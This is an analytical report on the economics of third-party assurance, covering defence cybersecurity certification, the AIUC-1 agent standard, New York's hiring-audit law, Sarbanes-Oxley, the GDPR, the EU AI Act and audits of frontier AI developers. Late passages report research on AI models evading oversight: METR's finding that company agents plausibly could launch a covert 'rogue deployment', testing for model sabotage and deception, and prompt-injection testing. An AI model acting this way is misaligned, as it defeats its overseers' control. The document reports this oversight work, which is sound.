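The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme is the clearest example of a buyer demanding more proof than assessors can supply. American defence contractors already had to protect sensitive government information, and CMMC required them to prove that they did. At Level 1, the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon) requires a yearly self-assessment against 15 requirements. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and the department planned to have outside firms check many contractors' compliance.

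The U.S. Department of War (2025) announced that Phase 1 of the programme would run from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and rely mainly on self-assessment. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the original timetable was for outside certification at Level 2 to begin in November 2026, government-led assessments at Level 3 in November 2027, and full application in November 2028.

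In its 2024 rule the department estimated that about 77,000 firms would need an outside Level 2 assessment. It put the cost over three years at roughly $105,000 for a small firm and $118,000 for a larger one, excluding the security work. A small firm would therefore spend about $35,000 a year, and at a 10% margin it would need at least $350,000 of annual defence sales to cover the assessment. A machine shop with a $200,000 contract would do better to leave the defence market, unless its customer paid more.

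The Pentagon's CMMC programme had too few assessors. In May 2026, experts said it needed thousands, not the hundred or so it had, to cut waiting times and fees (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). A month later PreVeil, which sells compliance products, reported that about 1,600 Level 2 certificates existed and that 100,000 contractors would need assessments over three years. It quoted Matt Travis, who heads the programme's accreditation body, as saying that some of the 105 approved firms were fully booked until the end of the year.

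ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck* reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February, when they had capacity for 1,496, and that their average use of capacity had stayed below 10% since the programme began. ISI blames contractors that were not ready to be assessed, which left assessors spending their time on advice and practice assessments.

Both accounts can be true, because an assessment firm may be fully booked with preparatory work while issuing few certificates. However, ISI and PreVeil both sell help to contractors, so each gains if its readers hurry. Even on ISI's figures, assessors working at full capacity for three years would complete about 54,000 certifications, well short of either estimate of demand. At February's actual pace, they would complete 4,500 in the same period.

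The outside assessments had been due to start on 10 November, but in July 2026 the department suspended them (Poireault, 2026, *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors*). Officials began a 60-day review focused on cost and complexity for smaller contractors (Alspach, 2026, *CMMC*). The shortage of assessors was probably part of the problem, since scarce assessors can charge more. In late October, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) described short- and medium-term steps from a task force the department had set up to fix the programme.

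Contractors still have to assess themselves, but they don't seem to trust the results. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that their scores reached a record high that summer, even as many contractors doubted the scores were accurate. This is a strong argument for outside assessment, although the evidence comes from a survey and does not show how inaccurate the scores were.

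Some demand for certification continued after the rule was paused. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, itself a CMMC assessor, in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, and security spending had hardly changed. Firms that answer an assessor's survey are probably more interested in certification than most. They may also expect the requirement to return, or have large customers that still want the certificate.

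An assessment firm that hired and trained staff for November 2026 lost its guaranteed customers four months beforehand. Next time it might wait until the requirement takes effect before hiring, which would make the next shortage of assessors worse. A government that wants enough assessors probably has to phase in the requirement slowly and keep to its dates.

### AIUC-1 step by step

AIUC-1 is the most developed attempt to give AI its own SOC 2. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often using other software. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* counts 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. The controls that apply depend on what the agent can do.

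Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). The vendor first chooses which agent to certify. AIUC reviews the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards, and helps the vendor close the gaps it finds. AIUC then tests the agent with simulated attacks, looking for false statements, leaked data, harmful output, unsafe use of other software, and vulnerability to prompt injection, where text from an outsider tricks the agent into following the outsider's instructions. Finally, an independent auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

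Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors and holds the certificate, says that testing uses thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents and happens at least quarterly. The full audit is annual. Quarterly testing is sensible because results can go out of date when a vendor changes its model, but a customer has to ask for the latest retest because, as Zeltser points out, the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

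Zeltser also notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". The vendor decides what counts as one, and which tools, data and uses the audit will cover. A bank could therefore buy a certified company's product and use an agent that the audit did not cover. He advises buyers to check exactly which agent and model version were audited, which is good advice for any AI certificate.

A further problem is that AIUC writes the standard, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, approves the auditors, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article about audits of AI developers, argues that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the evaluator helped design the controls under review. Her firm audits against AIUC-1, and AIUC seems to come close to doing this when it helps vendors close gaps. The outside auditor is a partial safeguard,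 but the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and AIUC still runs the technical tests.

More auditors have joined the scheme. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional approval in May, and Sensiba (2026) announced full approval in November. The British Standards Institution audits governance and operating controls for the scheme, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The supply of auditors may therefore grow faster than it did for CMMC, partly because these firms already sell similar audits. AIUC's own testing could still become a bottleneck, since every vendor needs it four times a year.

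### How the certificates differ

ISO/IEC 42001 assessors examine an organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk management rather than any one agent. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that an accredited body first reviews the management system's design and documents, then checks how well the system works. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year.

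National bodies, not ISO, accredit the assessors who certify companies to ISO 42001. ISO (2025) has published rules on the assessors' impartiality, conflicts of interest and competence. BSI, one of these assessors, now lists accreditation from the British, American and Dutch bodies.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | A service company's controls | An organisation's management of AI | A chosen AI agent and the controls around it |
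| Who writes the criteria | AICPA | International standards bodies | AIUC |
| Who does the work | Licensed accountants | Accredited certification bodies | AIUC tests; auditors it approves check the evidence |
| How long the result lasts | Covers a past date or period; buyers often want a new one each year | Three years, with annual checks | One year, with quarterly retests |

A vendor might reasonably buy all three. Fieldguide did, and Sensiba says the overlap between ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 makes it practical to pursue them together.

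In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly retests. They call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The more important effect may be on sales, because thousands of vendors already buy SOC 2 reports and their accountants can now offer an AI certificate at the same meeting. Customers who already ask for SOC 2 would need to add only one line to a questionnaire.

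### Are buyers asking for it?

Most of the evidence that customers demand AI certificates comes from firms that sell them. Schellman says corporate buyers increasingly include AI governance in their checks on vendors. In an announcement that Desai cites, the AICPA refers to "urgent demand". Both may be right, but we would expect them to report demand whether or not it existed.

Certificate holders' announcements suggest that they use the certificate more as a signal than to meet customers' requirements. ElevenLabs calls itself the first voice AI company with the certificate and AI insurance. KPMG presents itself as the first of the four largest accounting firms with an AIUC-1 certified product, and Fieldguide as the first AI platform for audit and advisory work. In November 2026 the software company BlackLine said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify (Bramwell,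 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Vendors have little reason to boast about a certificate that every customer requires, because their rivals would all have it too. Still, a vendor could have bought the certificate because one customer required it, and then publicised it.

Buyers have shown some interest. Schellman reported in a notice that AIUC's consortium had more than 60 security leaders from large companies, and KPMG later reported more than 250. Their involvement matters because they decide what to ask of suppliers, but joining a consortium is a much smaller commitment than turning away a supplier. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 to its public registry of security assessments, which makes certificates easier for buyers to check, though this doesn't show that they do check them.

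Contracts or tenders that name the certificate would be stronger evidence, as would vendors that can show they lost deals for lack of it. Zeltser, who has nothing obvious to gain from wider certification, treats demand as an open question. He writes that the clearest reason to pursue AIUC-1 "would be buyers asking for it", and gives reasons to consider it even if they don't. For now, AIUC-1 looks like a signal that its sellers hope will become a purchase requirement. SOC 2 made a similar change, but it took years and had help from laws that applied to the buyers.

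### Governments as buyers of AI

A government could speed this up by requiring an AI certificate in its own contracts. The United States has so far asked mainly for information and contract rights. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office directs agencies to protect their data, avoid dependence on one vendor, and secure terms that let them test and monitor the AI they buy. It applies to new federal tenders from October 2025. A companion memo requires testing before use and an impact assessment where AI has a large effect on people's rights or safety. A third memo, from December 2025, requires vendors of large language models to document their products and meet rules on accuracy and political neutrality.

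None of the three memos makes an outside certificate a general condition of sale. Agencies can test the AI themselves or rely on the vendor's documents. The rules therefore create demand for testing tools and paperwork, but much less for third-party assurance. AI sold to agencies as a cloud service also generally needs FedRAMP authorisation, which concerns the security of the service more than the behaviour of the model.

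British rules are lighter still. A procurement notice first issued in 2024 gives departments optional questions to ask bidders about their use of AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* proposes more for national security bodies, including a standard document in which suppliers set out evidence that a system is safe, and contract clauses that oblige them to share it. Such clauses would establish an assessor's access to information before the supplier was paid.

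Defence has the most relevant policy, the Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI (JSP 936), which guide the officials who decide how to assure each system. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that the policy had been useful in "anchoring and orientating" discussions with the ministry and the army, but that they needed more detail. Officials can decide to look for assurance because of a general instruction to make AI dependable, but an assessor needs to know what score the system has to reach.

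Besides the shortage of skilled staff, the interviewees had other reasons to use outside assessors. Some thought that hiring a firm would be cheaper than building a test centre. They also wanted an independent assessment instead of a vendor's assessment of its own product. These are reasons to buy a test for one's own use, so they suggest a market for testing services more than for certificates.

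Yet the same buyers often failed to ask for proof. Some assumed that any system they bought had already been checked. Senior officials and procurement staff might not know what evidence they could request from suppliers, and without recognised certificates for assessors they often used their own processes instead. One interviewee proposed that the government set the criteria and pass marks, have contractors show that they meet them, and then check the results itself or through a third party. This is close to how Cyber Essentials Plus and CMMC were meant to work, and it would give assessors a clear product to sell.

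Late funding and uncertain contracts are further obstacles. Karner and colleagues found that much of the British defence funding for autonomous systems would not arrive until 2027, and that assessors hesitated to develop services for pilots that might never lead to a larger contract. One interviewee said that buying AI the way the ministry buys tanks would produce "one model a decade". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* makes a similar criticism and recommends rewriting contracts to suit systems that can change after delivery. It also recommends that the ministry become a better-informed customer, which may have to happen first.

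## Laws that require an assessment

A mandate, or legal duty to obtain an assessment, applies to every firm that carries on the regulated activity, not just those selling to a customer who requires one. It can therefore create buyers where no customer has asked for proof. For example, an employer loses little when recruitment software wrongly rejects good applicants, but a city can still make the employer pay for a bias audit. New York City has tried this, with poor results so far.

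### What the law makes firms do

Some laws require firms to hire an outside assessor. Others require firms to assess themselves and keep the paperwork. Many only set rules for conduct and let firms decide whether to collect any evidence that they comply.

A law creates direct demand for audits only if it requires firms to hire an outside auditor. If 1,000 firms must each buy a $20,000 audit every year and all of them comply, auditors earn $20 million a year. If the same firms must assess themselves instead, they may use only their own staff, though many will buy software, templates or a consultant's time because they have never done such an assessment.

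A law that requires compliance but not proof of it creates demand for products and services that make a breach less likely, such as safety tools and legal advice. It can also discourage testing. An employer subject to a discrimination law might buy software to check its hiring for bias, but it might also avoid checking because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a bad result in court.

### When it pays to obey

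A firm that cares only about money will buy a required assessment if p·F + L > c. Here p is the chance that the authorities will penalise it this year for going without, F is the penalty, L is the profit it would lose from customers or investors who object, and c is the full cost of the assessment. Many firms obey laws without making this calculation, so the formula probably understates demand.

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools, such as software that scores CVs, to screen people for jobs or promotion. An employer must hire an independent auditor each year to compare how the tool treats people by sex, race and ethnicity, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

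New York City's *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets fines of $375 for a first violation of the rules on using a tool, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Every day of use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool daily for a year could owe $546,225. Langley (2026), in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, says his own firm charges $1,950 to audit one tool and that complex jobs commonly reach the low-to-mid five figures. A $1,950 audit is worth buying if the chance of the full fine is above about 1 in 280, and a $30,000 audit if it is above about 1 in 18.

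But the city might count only one day. The fine would then be $375, less than a fifth of the price of the cheap audit, so the employer would save money by skipping the audit even if it were certain to be caught.

Publishing the results can also be expensive. If publication raises the employer's chance of losing a $500,000 discrimination case by one percentage point, the expected cost of the cheap audit rises to $6,950. The chance of the full fine then has to exceed 1.3% for the audit to be worth buying. An employer can avoid both the audit and the fine by giving up the tool, so it will never pay more for an audit than the tool is worth to it.

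### Few audits in New York

A week after the law took effect, the audit firm ORCAA said demand had risen significantly since the law passed (Bloomberg Government, *New York City's AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies*, 2023). An employment lawyer interviewed for the same article thought many companies might stop using AI tools until they knew whether the law covered them.

That autumn, 155 students searched for audits on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that the students and the researchers who organised them found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

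*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which took hundreds of hours and had found 44 audit reports from 31 organisations by November 2024. It found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. Even at $30,000 each, 44 reports would have brought in $1.3 million over 16 months, shared among 11 auditors. Repeat business, which should make an annual audit attractive to sell, also appears to have been weak, since only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a successor in 2024.

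These counts leave out audits that employers bought and kept private. *Null Compliance* reports that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The law may therefore have led employers to buy more audits than the counts show, although an unpublished audit gives job applicants no assurance.

The published results suggest why other employers did not publish theirs. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the 2023 audits were below 0.8, yet auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below it. One employer posted an audit with ratios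 below 0.8 and later took it down.

### Who decides whether the law applies

The employer largely decides for itself whether it needs an audit. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. So two employers can use the same software and have different duties, and outsiders can't see how much weight either gives to the output.

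When the researchers contacted the employers in their sample, 26 replied, and 23 of those said, perhaps correctly, that the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer has broken the law. One company that replied used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs, so the law changed its behaviour without leading it to buy an audit.

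A vague scope also makes fines less likely, because the city has to prove that the law applies before it can impose one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations and had received no complaints by September 2024, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer is using.

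In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to interview employers and watch demonstrations of tools where appropriate. That could make fines much more likely, because a demonstration can show how an employer uses a score.

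Most employers lease their hiring software, but the law puts the audit duty on them instead of the vendor. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told CFO magazine (2023) that smaller employers should pass the requirement to their vendors because the employers lack enough data for a proper audit. Researchers found 19 audit reports in the law's first month, including five from vendors that the law did not cover. Employers probably required these vendors to have an audit before buying from them. The rules also let several employers pool their data, which reduced the number of audits that auditors could sell.

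New York's law doesn't set a pass mark, and some of the audits were poor. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated scores in place of real ones, and 83% of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants. An employer that only wants to satisfy the law has little reason to pay for better work.

### Section 404 and its price

Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is a more successful mandate. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess the company's financial controls in a yearly report, which led companies to ask their suppliers for audits. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give its own opinion on those controls.

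Larger companies first had to comply for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004. K. Raghunandan and Dasaratha Rama studied 660 manufacturers and found that average audit fees were 86% higher for 2004 than for 2003. In a Financial Executives International survey of 217 companies, the average first-year cost was $4.36 million. About $1.3 million of this went to the auditor for its opinion on the controls, $1.7 million went to other outside suppliers, and the rest was internal work. Firms selling advice and software can therefore earn more from an audit mandate than the auditors do.

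The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had expected an average cost of $91,000 per company, excluding the auditor's fee. The surveyed companies were far larger than average, with about $5 billion in revenue, but the estimate still looks much too low. Costs later fell, and the association's average for 2007 was $1.7 million. By then companies had documented their controls, and auditors were following a less demanding standard. An assurance firm that based its hiring plans on the first year's sales would have hired too many people.

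The cost was heaviest for small companies, which won exemptions from the auditor's opinion required by section 404(b) but still had to assess themselves. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and Congress made their exemption permanent in 2010. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with revenue below $100 million.

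The Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, found in 2013 that few exempt companies bought the opinion anyway. Investors seem to have pressed small companies for this extra opinion much less hard than they pressed public companies for audited accounts before 1933.

Larger companies could hardly ignore the requirement. The auditor's opinion goes in the annual report, so the SEC and investors can easily see if it is missing, and a company that doesn't file a complete report risks losing its stock exchange listing. In the formula, p is close to 1 and L is very large. Companies could also find an assessor easily because each already had an auditor.

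### Privacy software without privacy audits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created a large compliance market without generally requiring organisations to hire an auditor. Since 25 May 2018, organisations have had to keep records of how they use personal data, assess risky uses themselves, usually answer people's requests for their data within a month, and be able to show that they comply. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €1 billion in turnover could therefore face a €40 million fine, and a 1 in 200 chance of that fine would justify spending €200,000 to avoid it.

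The International Association of Privacy Professionals listed 44 vendors in its first directory of privacy technology in 2017, nearly 200 by late 2018 and more than 360 in 2021. The directory doesn't measure sales, and some of the growth may come from vendors learning that it existed. California's privacy law, which took effect in 2020, also brought in American customers. Even so, this many vendors are unlikely to have entered the market without expecting buyers.

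After the first rush, the larger vendors bought smaller ones and sold their products as a single package. Much of the lasting demand came from ongoing work, such as recording consent to cookies and answering people's requests about their data. OneTrust, one of the biggest vendors, cut about 950 jobs in June 2022, roughly a quarter of its staff. Many technology companies made cuts that year, so the layoffs are weak evidence that demand for privacy software had fallen.

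Third-party assurance was much less successful. The GDPR provides for voluntary certification, but regulators did not approve the first Europe-wide seal until October 2022, more than four years after the rules took effect. By then companies had spent heavily on compliance software, mostly without involving an outside assessor. Most AI laws resemble the GDPR more than section 404, so I expect them to create demand mainly for software and advice.

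### What the EU AI Act leaves to self-assessment

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the developer must check that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. For most uses on the Act's list of high-risk uses, the developer does this check itself. Only some systems need a check by a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national government.

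| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The developer |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the developer fully follows recognised European standards | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's law requires, often a notified body |

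A hiring tool that needs an outside audit in New York can therefore enter the European market on its developer's own assessment. The developer still has reason to buy help, because a breach can bring a fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But it is likely to spend its money on governance software, lawyers and consultants.

Missing standards could increase the demand for outside assessment. If European bodies have not finished the relevant standards when the rules start to apply, developers of biometric systems can't assess their own systems and must use a notified body. Private assessors won't get all of this work, because a public authority takes the notified body's place for systems meant for police, immigration and asylum authorities.

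Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, EU bodies reached a political agreement to delay them (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay doesn't remove the separate duties on general-purpose models.

### What the delay did to sales

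There is little public evidence of how the delay affected vendors' sales, but it must have disrupted some plans, because assurance providers told the DRCF in 2024 that they were prioritising services for the EU Act. They were not yet ready to offer assurance for British rules such as those on online safety.

A year later, when governments were already turning against new regulation, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) advised the industry in *Going pro?* to explain how its services help customers win business and earn revenue. They had interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts, who saw both regulation and market forces as reasons for the field to develop. Their advice suggests that some sellers were looking for a sales pitch that didn't depend on legal deadlines, but it predates the delay and so can't show the delay's effect.

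In the closest comparison, contractors surveyed after the Pentagon's security assessments were suspended had hardly changed their spending. But some defence contractors may have a large customer that still wants a certificate, which many developers of high-risk AI will lack.

The damage from a 16-month delay probably depends on what a vendor sells. A consultant with a one-off contract to document a system may do the same work later. A firm that charges $30,000 a year for monitoring compliance could permanently lose $40,000 from each customer that waits. Customers that have already bought the product may keep it if it is also useful as a safety tool.

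### Colorado drops its assessments

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. Companies using these systems for important decisions about people would also have had to complete yearly impact assessments, which they could do themselves. Legislators moved the starting date from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, described the earlier law as "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

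Colorado's new law removes the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It still requires informing consumers and keeping records when automated tools materially influence important decisions, such as whether to hire someone. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

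Colorado's replacement for its AI Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day.

Colorado's attorney general issued draft rules in October and said he would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this statement would not bind the attorney general, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Both positions give companies a reason to delay expensive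 purchases.

A vendor that built impact-assessment software for Colorado in 2024 would have seen the state postpone the requirement once and then drop it. It might still sell the software elsewhere or adapt it to keep the new records. But like the assessors who hired staff for the Pentagon's programme, it has good reason to be slower to invest the next time a government announces an assessment requirement.

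### What makes a mandate sell audits

Clear scope and enforcement depend on each other. Under section 404, a company can usually tell from its own finances whether it is exempt, and anyone can see whether a non-exempt company has obtained its auditor's opinion. In New York, outsiders can't tell which employers need an audit, so they can't tell which required audits are missing.

The city could fix much of this cheaply by making every large employer file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend the first part, a public collection of audits that employers must send to the enforcing agency. Without the signed statement, an employer could still avoid the law by filing nothing.

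A firm enforcement date lets sellers prepare and gives buyers a reason to act. Companies had two years' notice of the GDPR. New York passed its law in late 2021 but didn't publish final rules until April 2023, three months before it began enforcing them, so employers and auditors had little time to work out what a proper audit required.

The products firms buy depend largely on whether the law names a recognised assessor. Under Section 404, companies turned to their existing auditors, while under the GDPR most had to manage compliance themselves and bought software. New York requires an independent auditor but doesn't require that auditor to be licensed or accredited, so auditors can enter the market easily and employers have difficulty judging quality.

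I think enforcement most affects whether firms buy anything, while their decision to buy assurance depends mainly on whether there is a recognised assessor. The GDPR suggests that firms may still buy when enforcement is somewhat uncertain if the possible fine is very large. This ranking is tentative because it rests on only a few laws, which differ in many other ways. If it is right and the new dates hold, the EU AI Act's rules for biometric systems and regulated products are the parts most likely to create demand for outside assessments.

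## Outside audits of the largest AI developers

An audit rule for frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, would bring auditors very few customers even if it were strictly enforced. New York's hiring law, by contrast, applies to any employer that uses a covered tool. Audits of frontier developers could still affect many people, because thousands of other firms build products on their models.

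### A market with six customers

If six developers each paid $5 million a year for outside audits, the market would be worth $30 million a year, about 2% of the value that Frontier Economics attributed to AI assurance in Britain alone. An auditor that lost one of these customers would have at most five others to approach.

A specialist auditor would struggle to stay independent in so small a market. In accounting, a client commonly counts as a threat to the auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the firm's fees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A specialist that won all six contracts would get nearly 17% of its fees from each. Unless regulators accept a higher limit, most auditors will therefore need other work, as accounting firms and security testers already have.

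Anyone can test a public chatbot, but the most useful information is secret, and only the developer can show an assessor its unreleased models, security arrangements or records of release decisions. Developers therefore decide whether an assessor can do the work, even when somebody else is willing to pay for it. Few people have the skills to do it, and many of them own shares in the companies they would assess.

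Finally, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer. Suppose a $5 million audit would lead a developer to fix a security flaw, and the fix would cut the yearly chance of a $20 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. The audit would save $20 million a year on average. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, it would save only $2 million, less than the audit's price, and it has no commercial reason to pay for the audit.

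### Who does the testing, and who pays

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, has tested models from most of the large American developers. It is funded mostly by donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, but it does use large amounts of free model access from the companies.

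In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. That is more than twice the yearly revenue of the invented market, although donors may spread their payments over several years and METR also does research. A firm that wants to sell audits has to compete with METR, which is respected and doesn't charge for its work.

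Other private evaluators focus on specific risks. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, SecureBio works on biological risks, and Irregular, a commercial security firm, tests models' hacking skills. Some evaluators depend on developers for money as well as access. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it offers to pay its outside assessors, that some decline on principle, and that no payment depends on the results.

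Governments also test models, using public money. Before release, Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have found problems that developers then fixed. In May 2026 several developers agreed to give the American body early access to their models, according to the consultancy EY. An executive order in June set up a voluntary process in which the government can examine a model for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026).

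Little of this government testing helps customers choose a supplier. The framework for the American reviews was still confidential in September, when advocates asked the President to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Two months later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A free government test may also weaken demand for a private one, because the developer has already learned what experts would find.

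### What evaluators may see and publish

Most evaluators of frontier models have only "black-box" access, meaning they send the model questions and study its answers, much as a customer could. "Gray-box" access shows part of how the model works, such as its written reasoning. "White-box" access includes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely got access to a model more than a few weeks before its launch.

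Even when developers grant access, it can be difficult to use. They may limit an evaluator to very few questions an hour, or change the model halfway through the test without saying so, which makes the earlier results useless. They often won't promise not to train on the test questions. A model trained on those questions may do well on the next test without being any safer, so the evaluator has to write new ones.

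Contracts between developers and outside evaluators are mostly confidential, and developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them. OpenAI has published extracts from its testing agreements, which is an improvement. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has written a standard, AEF-1, that requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result.

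METR had much more access to the companies in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the companies' most capable internal models and learned how the companies were using them. METR concluded that the companies' own AI agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing.

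According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public version. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The companies' right of approval did not stop METR from publishing unflattering conclusions, but a company that disliked the report could still refuse to take part in the next one.

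Evaluators have to protect developers' secrets if they want to be invited back. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the organization sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who can see the most sensitive material. A commercial auditor would need similar arrangements before its first sale and would have to spread the cost across only a few customers.

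The pilot shows that four competing developers will let the same outsider examine their internal models. It provides much less evidence about whether they would pay for the work, because METR did not charge them.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue for "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts use non-public information to check a developer's claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. The paper's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions. AIUC and UL Solutions sell assurance, so both would benefit if developers took the advice.

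The paper's main argument for auditing whole companies is that an accurate test of one model can give a misleading picture of its developer. A developer might have a well-protected public chatbot and a more dangerous internal version with fewer safeguards. It might also guard its customer accounts carefully but store its model weights on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

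An auditor that looks at more of the company can rule out more of these mistakes but needs more time and access. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the reader can rely on the conclusion.

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor examines | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system, plus some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
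| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Key systems, internal records and staff interviews | Secret training runs; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The whole company, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

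At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for anything it can't test. For example, it might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its own models among the first level 1 audits. They accept that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

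At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not determined fraud. Level 4 is meant to catch fraud even by a company with the money and motivation to hide it. The paper compares this level to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

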